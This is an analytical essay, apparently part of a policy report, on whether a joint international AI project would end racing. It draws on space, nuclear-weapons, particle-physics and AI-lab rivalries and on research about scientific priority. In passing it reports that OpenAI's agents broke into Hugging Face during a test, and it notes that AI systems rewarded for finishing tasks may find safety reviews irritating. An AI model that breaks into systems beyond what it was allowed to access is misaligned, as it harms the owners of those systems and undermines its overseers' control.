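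Russia's threats to leave were more serious. In 2014, after the United States imposed sanctions over Crimea, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin said that Russia would not stay beyond 2020. American astronauts then depended on Russian rockets to reach the station, and he suggested that the United States use a trampoline instead. In July 2022 the head of the Russian space agency said that Russia would leave after 2024 and build its own station. In 2023 Russia agreed to stay until 2028.

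Sanctions and war explain Russia's threats to leave the International Space Station better than prestige does, although a government that wants others to treat it as an equal has a reason to remind them that it can leave. Russia would have lost a lot by leaving. Russian modules keep the station in orbit and American solar panels supply most of its electricity, so neither country could easily run its part alone. A member that left a joint AI project with a copy of the model weights would lose much less.

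### China's own station

China planned its separate space station before Congress passed the Wolf Amendment in 2011, so that law did not create the programme. The amendment stops NASA from working bilaterally with China unless Congress and the FBI specifically authorise it. The Chinese government had approved a three-step plan for human spaceflight on 21 September 1992, according to *China's Manned Space*, a presentation by China's first astronaut (Yang, 2011). The plan included a station from the start, and the government approved its construction in September 2010, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*.

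Prestige was one of China's reasons for pursuing human spaceflight. Chinese engineers explain the country's investment in space with a phrase meaning "a place for one's mat", which Lewis (2009), in *A Place For One's Mat*, likens to a seat at the table. Li Peng, the prime minister when China approved the human spaceflight plan, reportedly said that it might not be a wise decision but was "a decision that must be made", according to *China Takes Another Step Forward in Space*. But he also connected human spaceflight to the Gulf War and the need for real power, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to China's Manned Space Challenge*. An analyst told the Los Angeles Times (2000) that prestige "only goes so far" as an explanation.

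A country can seek the prestige of taking part without rushing. China finished its space station in late 2022, 30 years after approving the plan, whereas the United States reached the Moon eight years after Kennedy promised to go. China had less money and less experience, which explains some of the difference. But it was also content to repeat what others had done, and according to The Space Review, its government probably did not see itself as racing the United States.

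The Wolf Amendment did close off a Chinese role in the existing partnership. China has since become a host itself, agreeing in 2025 to train Pakistani astronauts to visit its station. American politicians still debate whether to repeal the ban. When the House Select Committee on China called for stricter enforcement in May 2026, its chairman began by praising the United States as "the world leader in space exploration" (*Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security*, 2026). He also wanted to protect American research from adversaries, so prestige and security are hard to separate here too.

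An AI project that excluded China would be in a similar position. China already has its own AI effort, and exclusion would encourage Beijing to gather its own group of members, as it has begun to do with WAICO.

### Sovereign models

Some governments want to be first in AI, while others want to be among the leading countries. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice-President J. D. Vance said that the United States was the leader in AI and that the administration planned to keep it that way. At the same summit, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she wanted Europe to be "one of the leading AI continents". South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has set the goal of making his country one of the top three AI powers. The United States and China hold the first two places, so only one other country can be in the top three.

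Many governments support a sovereign model, one that the country's own institutions train and control. Switzerland's public universities released one called Apertus in September 2025. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to compete to build one. In January 2026 it dropped the internet company Naver, partly because Naver's model used a component from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Countries also have practical reasons to build sovereign models. Washington's order cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models gave other governments a good reason not to depend on American companies. National models may handle local languages better, and building them trains engineers.

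A country can already download open models and run them on its own machines, where no foreign government can switch them off. These models are often better than anything a mid-sized country could train from scratch. A government that still trains its own may worry that foreign models have hidden flaws or that developers will stop releasing open ones. It may also want the prestige of building one. South Korea's rule on foreign components is consistent with either kind of motive.

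Most of these programmes do little to speed up frontier AI because they are so far behind it. OpenAI would not shorten its safety tests because of Apertus. The main drawback of competing for this kind of prestige is that it uses chips and engineers that a joint project could employ.

### Would a share of the credit be enough?

A part-share in the project could satisfy many of the countries that want to belong, if it came with something visible. An AI model has no physical parts to carry a flag, but a member could host a data centre, run a testing institute or release a version of the common model in its own language under a national name. None of these would require the project to train its models faster.

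Members would still compete for the best sites. MacAskill proposes splitting the computing capacity evenly between the United States and the other founders. This would avoid a single contest like the one between Cadarache and Rokkasho to host ITER, but eight countries would still compete for the second half. If they all had to agree, as ITER's partners did, the project could lose a year or more before it started, while existing companies carried on as before.

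The United States would be harder to satisfy. It already leads, so sharing the credit would be a loss. With its majority stake, it could present the project as an American achievement, but the other members might then feel like junior partners, and the Super Collider failed to attract countries on those terms. Members could reduce this problem by giving the project a neutral name and announcing its results jointly, if Washington agreed.

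If the project left China out, its members would also still want to be first. The project would be one of two contestants, as the United States was in the space race in 1961, and several governments instead of one would feel humiliated if China got ahead. Their leaders might press the project to announce a breakthrough early. A merger among allies would then move their quarrels over credit inside the project, but the kind of competition for prestige that speeds developers up would remain.

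If both countries joined, neither could beat the other, and their leaders would have to find prestige in the cooperation itself. They have a precedent from July 1975, when an American and a Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit and their crews shook hands. The docking system let either craft take the active role, which suited two governments that wanted to appear as equals. *Howdy Partner!* describes the mission as an attempt by the Nixon and Ford administrations to advertise better relations with Moscow. Critics of that policy called the flight an escape from problems on Earth. By the end of the decade relations had collapsed, and American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995.

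## Would teams inside the project race each other?

A joint project's research teams would share an employer but, like its member countries, would still be rivals. They would compete for budget, computing power and credit, and sometimes to stay open, because a director who has to save money may close a team. How hard they compete depends largely on how the director divides these resources and credit among them.

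Suppose two equally good teams are developing new training methods, and each must decide whether to spend a month testing its method for safety. The project will give out 100 units of computing time next year. If both teams test, or neither does, each has an even chance of finishing first. If only one tests, the other finishes first 90 per cent of the time. Each skipped test also raises the chance of an accident by 10 percentage points, and in an accident each team would lose the equivalent of 100 units.

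If the first team to finish gets all the computing time, a team that skips the safety test gains 40 units on average and loses 10 to added risk. Both teams therefore skip it, so their chances of winning stay even and each loses 20 units to added risk. If the winner gets 60 units and the loser 40, skipping gains a team only 8 units, so both run the test. The project has no outside rival in this example, so the race comes entirely from the rule for sharing computing time. A director could also prevent the race by giving the tests to a separate group that can hold a method back.

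### Livermore against Los Alamos

The United States deliberately kept two rival laboratories in nuclear weapons design. Los Alamos had built the first atomic bombs. In 1952 the government opened a second laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because the physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Livermore's task was to pursue designs different from those of Los Alamos, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). This reduced the risk that every designer in the country would have the same blind spot.

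Livermore's first two devices, tested in March and April 1953, each produced only about 0.2 kilotons. A third fell short in April 1954, and the laboratory had its first success on 1 March 1955, according to *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025), a list compiled by the local watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs. In *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory* (2023), an article published by Los Alamos, Bartman writes that scientists at Los Alamos were gleeful about the first two failures. He also quotes a joke a Livermore scientist made in the late 1980s: "The Soviets are the competition, but Los Alamos is the enemy."

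The political scientist Sybil Francis, who wrote her doctoral thesis on the two laboratories, believes that their rivalry drove innovation in the arms race at least as much as the rivalry with the Soviet Union did. She told Markoff (2011), in *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race*, that the competition between the laboratories also made Livermore more willing to take risks. Her comparison with the Soviet rivalry is probably too strong, because her thesis, *Warhead politics*, lists military demand among the main influences on the laboratories' strategies, and the armed forces wanted new warheads largely because of the Soviet Union. The thesis also mentions an informal rule against duplicating each other's work, which may explain why the rivalry produced unusual designs more than two versions of the same one.

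The warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile shows how hard it is to separate rivalry between laboratories from rivalry with the Soviet Union. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Polaris program* reports that Teller told a Navy-sponsored study in 1956 that a much lighter one-megaton warhead was feasible within five years. A junior laboratory looking for work has good reason to make such promises. But by Livermore's account, Los Alamos took only a token part in the study that led to Livermore's assignment in August 1957, so the two were hardly racing to build the warhead. The original target date was 1963. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, officials asked for the warhead several years earlier, and the Navy deployed it in 1960.

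The hurry contributed to defects in the Polaris warhead. Engineers discovered that an accident could set off a nuclear explosion in it, and a moratorium on nuclear tests that began in late 1958 kept them from proving a new design. They added a safety wire that a motor would pull out before use, but the wire turned brittle in storage. By the mid-1960s, officials thought that half or more of the warheads in some versions might fail to explode. Fear of the Soviet Union and the halt in testing explain these defects better than competition with Los Alamos does.

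The small, light warheads that followed the first hydrogen bomb are better evidence for the effect of competition between Los Alamos and Livermore than the bomb itself. An article in Washington Monthly reports historians' view that this competition gave America the hydrogen bomb sooner, but that is doubtful for the first one. Los Alamos designed the device, which the United States tested on 1 November 1952, only two months after Livermore opened. The prospect of a second laboratory may still have pushed Los Alamos to work faster.

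### Rivals as reviewers

Los Alamos and Livermore held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War and shared the results of failed tests. Los Alamos showed that a Livermore idea for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb would not work. Few people outside the two laboratories had the knowledge to do this, and a colleague at Livermore would have had less reason to try. But a rival's judgement can be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists reviewed a Los Alamos warhead called the W88 and mistakenly concluded that its design was unsafe, according to Washington Monthly.

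Reviews became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and designers lost their best way of finding mistakes. In 2008, the laboratories' directors started a process in which each director asks a team from the other laboratory to assess the weapons he is responsible for. The team uses its own methods and reports only to him. No funding depends on the result, and directors told the National Academies that the absence of a winner or loser was an important reason for the process's success.

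The two laboratories also keep their computer codes separate, because teams that shared a code would share its errors. They do share machines, and Bartman reports that Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, each get a third of the time on Livermore's Sierra supercomputer.

A contest between the laboratories in the mid-2000s to design a Reliable Replacement Warhead went worse. Each had to criticise the other's design in a large meeting, in front of the officials and military customers who would judge them. The criticism improved both designs, but according to the National Academies it caused resentment and a distrust, still present in 2015, of the government's nuclear weapons agency. The National Academies recommend that rival teams review each other's work, and have a chance to answer criticism, before anyone presents the designs to outsiders.

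The contest also shows that competition need not reward risk. Hafemeister writes in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* that in March 2007 the agency chose Livermore's more cautious design, which had already been through a nuclear test, over a more creative, untested one from Los Alamos. Livermore had been the bolder laboratory in 1953, when designers could test unusual ideas in the desert, but the 2007 warhead had to enter service without new nuclear testing, so caution was worth more. Congress later cancelled the programme.

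### Thor, Jupiter and Vanguard

In 1955 the US Army and the Air Force each proposed a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles, and the government let both go ahead. By November 1956 the Air Force had won control of both missiles, its own Thor and the Army's Jupiter, according to notes on Armacost's *The Thor-Jupiter Controversy*. That month Defense Secretary Charles Wilson limited the Army's artillery missiles to a range of 200 miles. Time's *The Big Miss in Missiles* reported that the Army kept developing Jupiter anyway, hoping he would change his mind.

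The Army and the Air Force fought over credit as well as money. An Army colonel, John Nickerson, leaked secret documents to defend the Army's Jupiter missile, and a court martial punished him in 1957. *The Great Missile Hoax*, a partisan pro-Air Force attack in Air & Space Forces Magazine, complained that the Army's supporters presented every routine launch as a triumph, even the failed ones.

In the summer of 1957 Wilson ordered a committee of three to merge the two missiles into one. Two of its members were the generals who ran the Army's and the Air Force's missile programmes, according to Time. The committee had not settled on a single missile when Sputnik went up, and the government then put both into production.

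The rivalry caused duplication. It also provided some insurance, because Thor's first four launches failed while Jupiter flew successfully at long range in May 1957. But Thor succeeded that September, and the government kept paying for both missiles. It had withdrawn all the Thors and Jupiters from Europe by the end of 1963. The case is weaker evidence about haste, because both services were also hurrying to match Soviet missiles.

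The Army was more successful with satellites. In 1955 a government panel chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket to launch the first American satellite, rejecting an Army proposal. The Army kept its own rocket in use by testing nose cones for the Jupiter missile with it. In September 1956 the rocket flew more than 3,000 miles with a dummy top stage, and with a live one it could probably have put a satellite into orbit.

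On 6 December 1957, two months after Sputnik, a Vanguard rocket exploded on its launch pad in front of the press. It was the first Vanguard flight with all three stages live. Engineers regarded it as a test, but the White House had presented it as the American answer to Sputnik. The Army launched the satellite Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, 84 days after it got permission. America had this working alternative only because the Army's team had not disbanded after losing to Vanguard. The haste behind Vanguard's failure came from competition with the Soviet Union, not from the Army, which had no permission to compete until November.

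### The Soviet Moon programme

The Soviet state owned its whole space industry, but the design bureaus that developed its rockets and aircraft competed fiercely. Each chief designer needed support from the Communist Party's leaders. Vladimir Chelomei, who wanted to move from cruise missiles into space, had hired the son of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. In August 1964 the government assigned Chelomei to send cosmonauts around the Moon and Sergei Korolev, who had launched Sputnik, to land them on it. The two projects needed different rockets and spacecraft. After Khrushchev fell from power that October, Chelomei lost influence, and a year later officials replaced his spacecraft with one of Korolev's.

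Korolev also fell out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines. Korolev wanted to burn kerosene with liquid oxygen in his Moon rocket, the N1. Glushko preferred toxic propellants that were easier to store, and refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau mostly made aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's engines were small, so the N1's first stage needed 30 of them.

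The Soviet programme never test-fired the N1's complete first stage on the ground, to save the time and money of building a test stand. All four launches, between 1969 and 1972, failed within two minutes. NASA had test-fired the complete first stage of its Moon rocket more than two years before the rocket first flew. American companies had competed for the Apollo contracts, but NASA chose one design and could make the winners cooperate.

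Rivalry between the bureaus caused duplication and kept the best engine designer off the most important rocket. It explains the missing ground test less well, because the Soviet Union had started late and was trying to catch the United States. Dividing its smaller budget among several bureaus can't have helped, though. In 1974 Glushko took charge of Korolev's old bureau and stopped work on the N1 when the next rocket was almost ready to fly.

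### ATLAS and CMS at CERN

Two large teams at CERN, ATLAS and CMS, have competed for decades with much better results. Each has about 3,000 scientists and runs one of the Large Hadron Collider's two general-purpose detectors. The detectors use different magnets and separate software, and each cost roughly half a billion Swiss francs to build. CERN deliberately duplicates the work because no other machine in the world could check a discovery made at the collider.

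The accelerator delivers about the same number of collisions to both detectors, so neither team can get ahead by winning more machine time. While searching for the Higgs boson, each team kept its results from the other. Both announced the discovery on 4 July 2012, and the agreement between their results made it much more convincing than either result would have been alone.

In December 2015 both teams reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at about the same energy, a possible sign of an unknown particle. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about it, but by August 2016 the effect had disappeared from the larger data set. Neither team had claimed a discovery. Particle physicists claim one only when chance would produce the result less than once in three million tries, and both teams kept to that standard although each wanted to be first.

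Having two teams is not enough to prevent mistakes. In the early 1980s, two teams at CERN, UA1 and UA2, raced to find the W boson, and UA1 correctly announced it first. In 1984 UA1 also reported signs of the top quark at about a quarter of its true mass, but later data did not support the claim. Rivalry may have encouraged UA1 to announce early, though its scientists could have misread the data even without a rival.

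### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google ran two major AI laboratories for nine years. It started Google Brain in 2011 and bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. The two laboratories built separate large language models, and press reports described tension between them over computing power and over DeepMind's wish for more independence. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged them as Google DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said combining their talent and computing power would speed up the company's progress in AI.

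The merged laboratory released its Gemini models that December. In February 2024 Google suspended Gemini's ability to make pictures of people after it drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users a few weeks before publishing a safety report on it.

These episodes look like haste, but the obvious cause is competition from outside Google. In a February 2025 memo, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged staff working on Gemini to put in about 60 hours a week, saying that the final race to AGI had begun. The merger probably ended a good deal of duplicated work, and Google used the savings to go faster. We can't tell how much difference the merger made, because Google was also spending far more on computing, and outsiders know little about rivalry between teams inside the new laboratory.

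The same could happen in a joint project with a serious outside competitor. Ending the rivalry between its teams would make the project more efficient, and its directors might use that efficiency to move faster.

### Insurance against failure, and against accidents

The first argument for deliberate competition is that one team may succeed if the other fails. If two teams each have a 30 per cent chance of failing, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 9 per cent. If they share code, training data and assumptions, that chance could be close to 30 per cent. This is why the laboratories' separate codes and the different magnets at CERN are valuable.

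Rivals also have the skill and the motive to find each other's mistakes. Forethought counts the loss of this scrutiny, which can expose malpractice, as a drawback of merging Western AI companies. Two teams inside one project could restore some of it, but less reliably, because the same director could silence both.

The insurance argument is much weaker when failure is dangerous. A second team lowers the chance that nobody succeeds but raises the chance that somebody causes an accident. If each team has a 5 per cent chance of a serious accident, two teams have almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one. Livermore's first two devices exploded too weakly, which embarrassed the laboratory but hurt nobody. An AI system can fail by being more capable than its developers expected, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

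This is a good reason to duplicate the checking of a frontier model but not its training. Two teams that independently search one model for dangerous behaviour do not create a second dangerous model. They would still compete, since each would like to find what the other missed, but a team that rushed its search would risk looking careless.

The historical cases differ mainly in how rivals got their resources and who checked the work.

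| Case | How rivals got resources | Who checked the work | Main effect of rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and Livermore, until 1992 | Contests for each warhead, while both laboratories stayed open | Nuclear tests, and occasionally the other laboratory | Bolder designs and some useful checking |
| Los Alamos and Livermore's reviews since 2008 | No funding at stake in the reviews | The other laboratory, in private | Better checking |
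| Thor and Jupiter | One service was to get the whole mission | Flight tests, and a committee that included both sides | Duplication and quarrels over credit |
| Soviet Moon programme | Support from political leaders | No body strong enough to insist on a full ground test | Duplication and withheld help |
| ATLAS and CMS | Long-term funding and equal numbers of collisions | Each team's own reviewers, under a common standard of proof | Better checking |
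| Google Brain and DeepMind, before 2023 | Budgets and chips from one parent company | Mostly internal, so outsiders know little | Duplication |

Rivalry improved the work most clearly where a team's survival did not depend on winning. This pattern rests on only six cases, and other differences between them could explain it. Particle physicists may be more careful than missile generals, and the search for the Higgs boson was not under military pressure.

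### Several companies under contract

MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would contract its work to one or more existing AI companies. A single contractor would be simplest, but nobody else would have the skill to judge its models. Several contractors would still be rivals, and how much they competed would depend on the terms of their contracts.

The worst arrangement would be for each company to train its own frontier model, with the next contract going to the best performer. The reward would be close to winner-take-all, so the companies would race much as they do now, but with public money. Bonuses for meeting deadlines would make this worse. Since member governments would vote on the choice of contractor, companies would also have reason to court them, much as Chelomei courted Khrushchev.

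A safer contract would guarantee each company several years of work and a fixed share of the computing time, as the weapons laboratories share the Sierra supercomputer. The companies would work on one common AI model and hand over every improvement in training methods. In Gan's model, sharing findings removes the gain from getting ahead. In practice, a company that expected the project to end would keep its best ideas to use later. A dispute over who owned the methods could also cripple the project, as a similar dispute helped to cripple the Franco-German fighter programme. The project would probably have to buy the rights to the methods at the start, at a high price.

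The companies could also take different roles, with one training the model while others test it. Rival testers would know enough to find serious faults, but a company that hoped to take over the training might exaggerate them. If the companies took turns, a tester might go easy on the trainer and expect the same favour later. Testers could reduce both problems by sending their findings privately to the project's own safety staff before member governments saw them, and by giving the trainer time to reply.

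Those staff would need the power to stop a training run, and some should come from outside the companies. Sandia's own reviews missed a mathematical error that its engineers had made in a warhead's arming system. A British reviewer who had never worked on weapons systems found the error, according to the National Academies.

Guaranteed funding would also make the companies less eager, and some would do mediocre work. A project with a long lead could tolerate that, but if members feared an outside rival, the project would be tempted to bring back prizes for speed, and its director could do so without changing the treaty.

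## Would researchers' ambition still push the work forward?

Even if a joint project guaranteed every team its funding, individual scientists might still hurry to beat others to a discovery. Scientists compete for priority, the credit for being first, even in fields where nobody expects to get rich.

### Why being first matters

The sociologist Robert Merton explained this competition in 1957. Once a scientist publishes a discovery, anyone may use it, and the scientist keeps only colleagues' recognition of having found it first. Merton noticed that even shy and modest scientists fought over who was first, and that friends with nothing to gain often fought on their behalf. He therefore blamed science's reward system more than scientists' vanity. If he was right, a joint project might reduce the competition by changing what it rewards, but could not avoid it by hiring humbler people.

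Scientists can usually claim priority only by publishing, so the desire for it both spreads knowledge and encourages haste. Charles Darwin complained that biologists rewarded hasty, careless descriptions by attaching to each species the name of the first person to describe it.

### What it costs to come second

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how much scientists lose when a rival team makes the same discovery public first. Their data came from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists in this field upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time their paper appears, usually two to six months later. If two teams upload the same structure before either is public, neither can have copied the other's finished work. Hill and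 Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects, and counted the team whose structure became public first as the winner.

Papers by losing teams received 21 per cent fewer citations and were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Most of the citation gap came from the journals that accepted the papers. The loser still got 44 per cent of the two papers' combined citations, which is far from winner-take-all. After a loss, beginners' later work received 34 per cent fewer citations, against 16 per cent fewer for veterans. Reputation mattered too, because an obscure laboratory that beat a famous one got only 46 per cent of the combined citations.

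Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists what they expected to happen if a competitor published first. The biologists were much too pessimistic:

| | What scientists expected | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost by coming second | 59% | 21% |

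Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the costs "are catastrophic when they're probably not".

Exaggerated fears of finishing second could be enough to start a race. In the earlier example of two teams, skipping a safety test raised a team's chance of finishing first from 50 to 90 per cent but added risk equivalent to losing 10 units. Suppose two scientists face the same choice, with 100 units of credit to divide. At the 56 to 44 split that Hill and Stein measured, skipping the test gains a scientist about 5 units, so both run it. If both believe the survey's figure, they expect a split of about 71 to 29, and skipping seems to gain about 17 units. Both then skip the test, even though most of the loss they fear would not happen. A project that shared credit more evenly would therefore also have to convince its staff that it did.

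### Faster and worse

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used the same archive to ask whether competition lowers quality. The archive includes objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how finely the experiment resolved the molecule. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential, meaning the citations a scientist could have predicted before starting. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60 per cent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Scientists also finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and these structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

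Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins are simply harder to work on by looking at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams meant to add a wide variety of structures to the archive. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and care less about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but much less steeply. Hill and Stein's preferred estimate is that competition lowered the quality of the most promising structures by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months. They also ran an experiment with researchers from several fields, in which those led to expect strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

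The publicly funded groups, the closest thing in these data to a joint project, took about seven months on average to go from collecting data to uploading a structure, compared with about 20 for other scientists. Their structures were simpler, they seldom waited to write a paper, and their mission was to release results quickly. This suggests that removing the contest for priority would make scientists more careful with the most exciting work, but that the pace of the whole project would depend on what its funders asked for.

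Later teams usually corrected the hasty structures by repeating the experiment, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost a total of $1.5–8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer might not get a second chance if a hasty release did serious harm.

### The Manhattan Project after Germany

Curiosity is harder to measure than priority because it leaves no citations. The closest historical test of whether it persists once a rival is gone is the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of its scientists, including the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. Miller (2005), in *leaving manhatten project*, quotes Rotblat's explanation that the Allies needed a bomb solely to stop Germany from using one.

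In November 1944, American investigators following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German bomb programme had barely begun. When Rotblat learned that Germany had given up, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat had doubted for some time that Germany could be ahead, but he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat* that he kept working because the Germans might have found a shortcut. Fear of a rival can evidently keep people working long after the evidence for it weakens, as long as nobody can rule out a surprise.

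*Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article Rotblat published in 1985, lists the reasons other scientists gave for staying on the bomb project. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove right, and the scientists who gave this reason wanted to postpone debate until after the first test. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide.

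He was writing 40 years later and had to rely on conversations from before he left and long afterward, because security officials had forbidden him to discuss his reasons for leaving. Curiosity is also a fairly easy reason to give someone who disapproves of the work.

Curiosity could explain why scientists stayed at Los Alamos without explaining why they hurried. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that work sped up after Germany surrendered because everyone wanted the bomb ready before the war ended (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). He had suggested design changes that would have used the scarce bomb material more efficiently, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, rejected them because they would have caused a delay.

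The war with Japan explains this haste better than curiosity does. Japan had no serious bomb programme, so the Americans were not racing another developer, but soldiers were still dying. President Truman also wanted a successful test before he met Stalin at Potsdam in July 1945. Groves had said over dinner in March 1944, with Rotblat present, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Sunk cost also played a part. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. These pressures would have kept the project going even without the physicists' curiosity.

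Curiosity also faded once the bombs had worked. The staff of Los Alamos fell from more than 3,000 to about 1,000 after the war, as many scientists returned to universities. But some of those who remained still took needless risks. In May 1946 the physicist Louis Slotin was demonstrating an experiment with two metal half-shells around a bomb core, holding them apart with a screwdriver instead of the spacers he should have used. The screwdriver slipped, and the radiation killed him nine days later. Overconfidence and habit explain this better than rivalry does, and a merger would not remove either.

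### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

Oppenheimer's best-known remark about curiosity comes from the same 1954 hearing, which was to decide whether he could keep his access to nuclear secrets. He testified that when an idea is "technically sweet", people pursue it first and argue about what to do with it only after it works. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes an annex he signed saying that such a bomb "should never be produced". In early 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. Oppenheimer said he could not imagine the committee writing in the same tone if it had known in 1949 what it learned by 1951.

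The better design did not answer the moral objection in the annex, yet it seems to have changed his mind. But he made the remark while defending himself against people who thought his opposition disloyal, so a technical explanation was safer for him than a moral one. The United States also had a rival, since the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. His remark is good evidence that an elegant idea can weaken a scientist's objections, but it cannot show how hard scientists would push a dangerous project if nobody else could build the weapon.

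### What moves AI researchers

In 2015 the New Yorker reported that Nick Bostrom had asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, why he continued with research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". In 2023, after leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the thought that somebody else would otherwise have done the work. A merger would weaken that excuse because fewer others could do the work, but it would not make discovery less attractive.

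Moves between companies show what researchers choose when they have alternatives, though each move has several motives. Pay clearly matters. In June 2025 Altman said Meta had offered members of his staff $100 million signing bonuses, though Meta's technology chief said only a few senior people had received such offers. Several OpenAI researchers joined Meta's new superintelligence laboratory that summer, and at least two of the laboratory's recruits went back to OpenAI within weeks. Zuckerberg said recruits asked to manage as few people and have as many chips as possible, but he had an interest in playing down the role of money.

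Mission seems to matter too. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. Part of the difference must come from size, since Anthropic was smaller and growing fast, with many jobs to fill and fewer people to lose. Jan Leike, who helped run OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned in May 2024 and soon joined Anthropic. He said that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing time, so mission and resources are hard to separate in his case.

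Some researchers have acted against their own ambition. The OpenAI employees who signed the 2026 petition for a coordinated slowdown asked for a limit on their own work. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned that February and wrote in a public letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions, though he mentioned other world crises as well as AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the requirement.

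These cases make it hard to believe that AI researchers as a group simply want to go fast. But a petition is weaker evidence than a resignation, because even an ambitious scientist who feared losing a race could sign one, knowing that a slowdown that binds everyone would not put anyone behind their rivals. Resignations are rare, and people who disagree with their employer's pace often continue similar work elsewhere.

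### When AI systems do more of the research

Structural biology has already been through a version of this change. In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicted many protein structures almost as accurately as experiments could, and its public database now holds more than 200 million predictions. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Automation made it less valuable to be first to solve an ordinary protein's structure, and the competition moved to a smaller group of people, including those who built the AI system.

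If AI systems do most of the research in a joint project, the ambitions of the few people who decide what the systems work on will matter most. Other staff would have much less influence by quitting in protest. Los Alamos would have slowed down if half its physicists had left with Rotblat, but a project whose AI systems write the code and run the experiments could lose half its researchers and carry on.

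Automation would also make safety reviews feel slower. A two-week review lengthens a four-week experiment by half. If AI systems can finish the experiment in a day, the same review makes it take 15 times as long, and a curious scientist will find the wait much more irritating. The director could review experiments in batches, but would then have to decide which ones were safe to start without a review. Replacing impatient people with AI systems would not necessarily solve this problem, because developers often train such systems by rewarding them for completing tasks.

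### Changing the rewards

A joint project could keep a sealed register of findings, which its scientists could use to prove what they found and earn credit without publishing anything dangerous. The Protein Data Bank similarly lets entries stay hidden for a period. Scientists might then race to register, but the project could prevent this by giving equal credit to everyone who registers the same finding within, say, six months. Some journals already offer a similar grace period to authors whose rivals publish first.

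Large physics collaborations share credit much more widely. In 2015 the two main teams at CERN's collider published a joint measurement of the Higgs boson's mass with more than 5,000 authors. When everyone's name is on the paper, publishing a month earlier does little for any one author. Members still compete for conference talks and senior posts, but their colleagues award these partly for careful work. But shared credit alone would probably not slow an AI project. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 authors, and Google was hurrying to catch OpenAI at the time.

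Secure jobs should help beginners most, since they lose the most when a rival publishes first. But security can also lead to more discoveries. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found in 2011 that biologists with long-term funding that tolerated early failure published many more highly cited papers than similar scientists on ordinary grants. A joint project that gave its best capability researchers tenure might therefore get more breakthroughs from them and reach dangerous capabilities sooner. It could offer the longest contracts to safety researchers instead.

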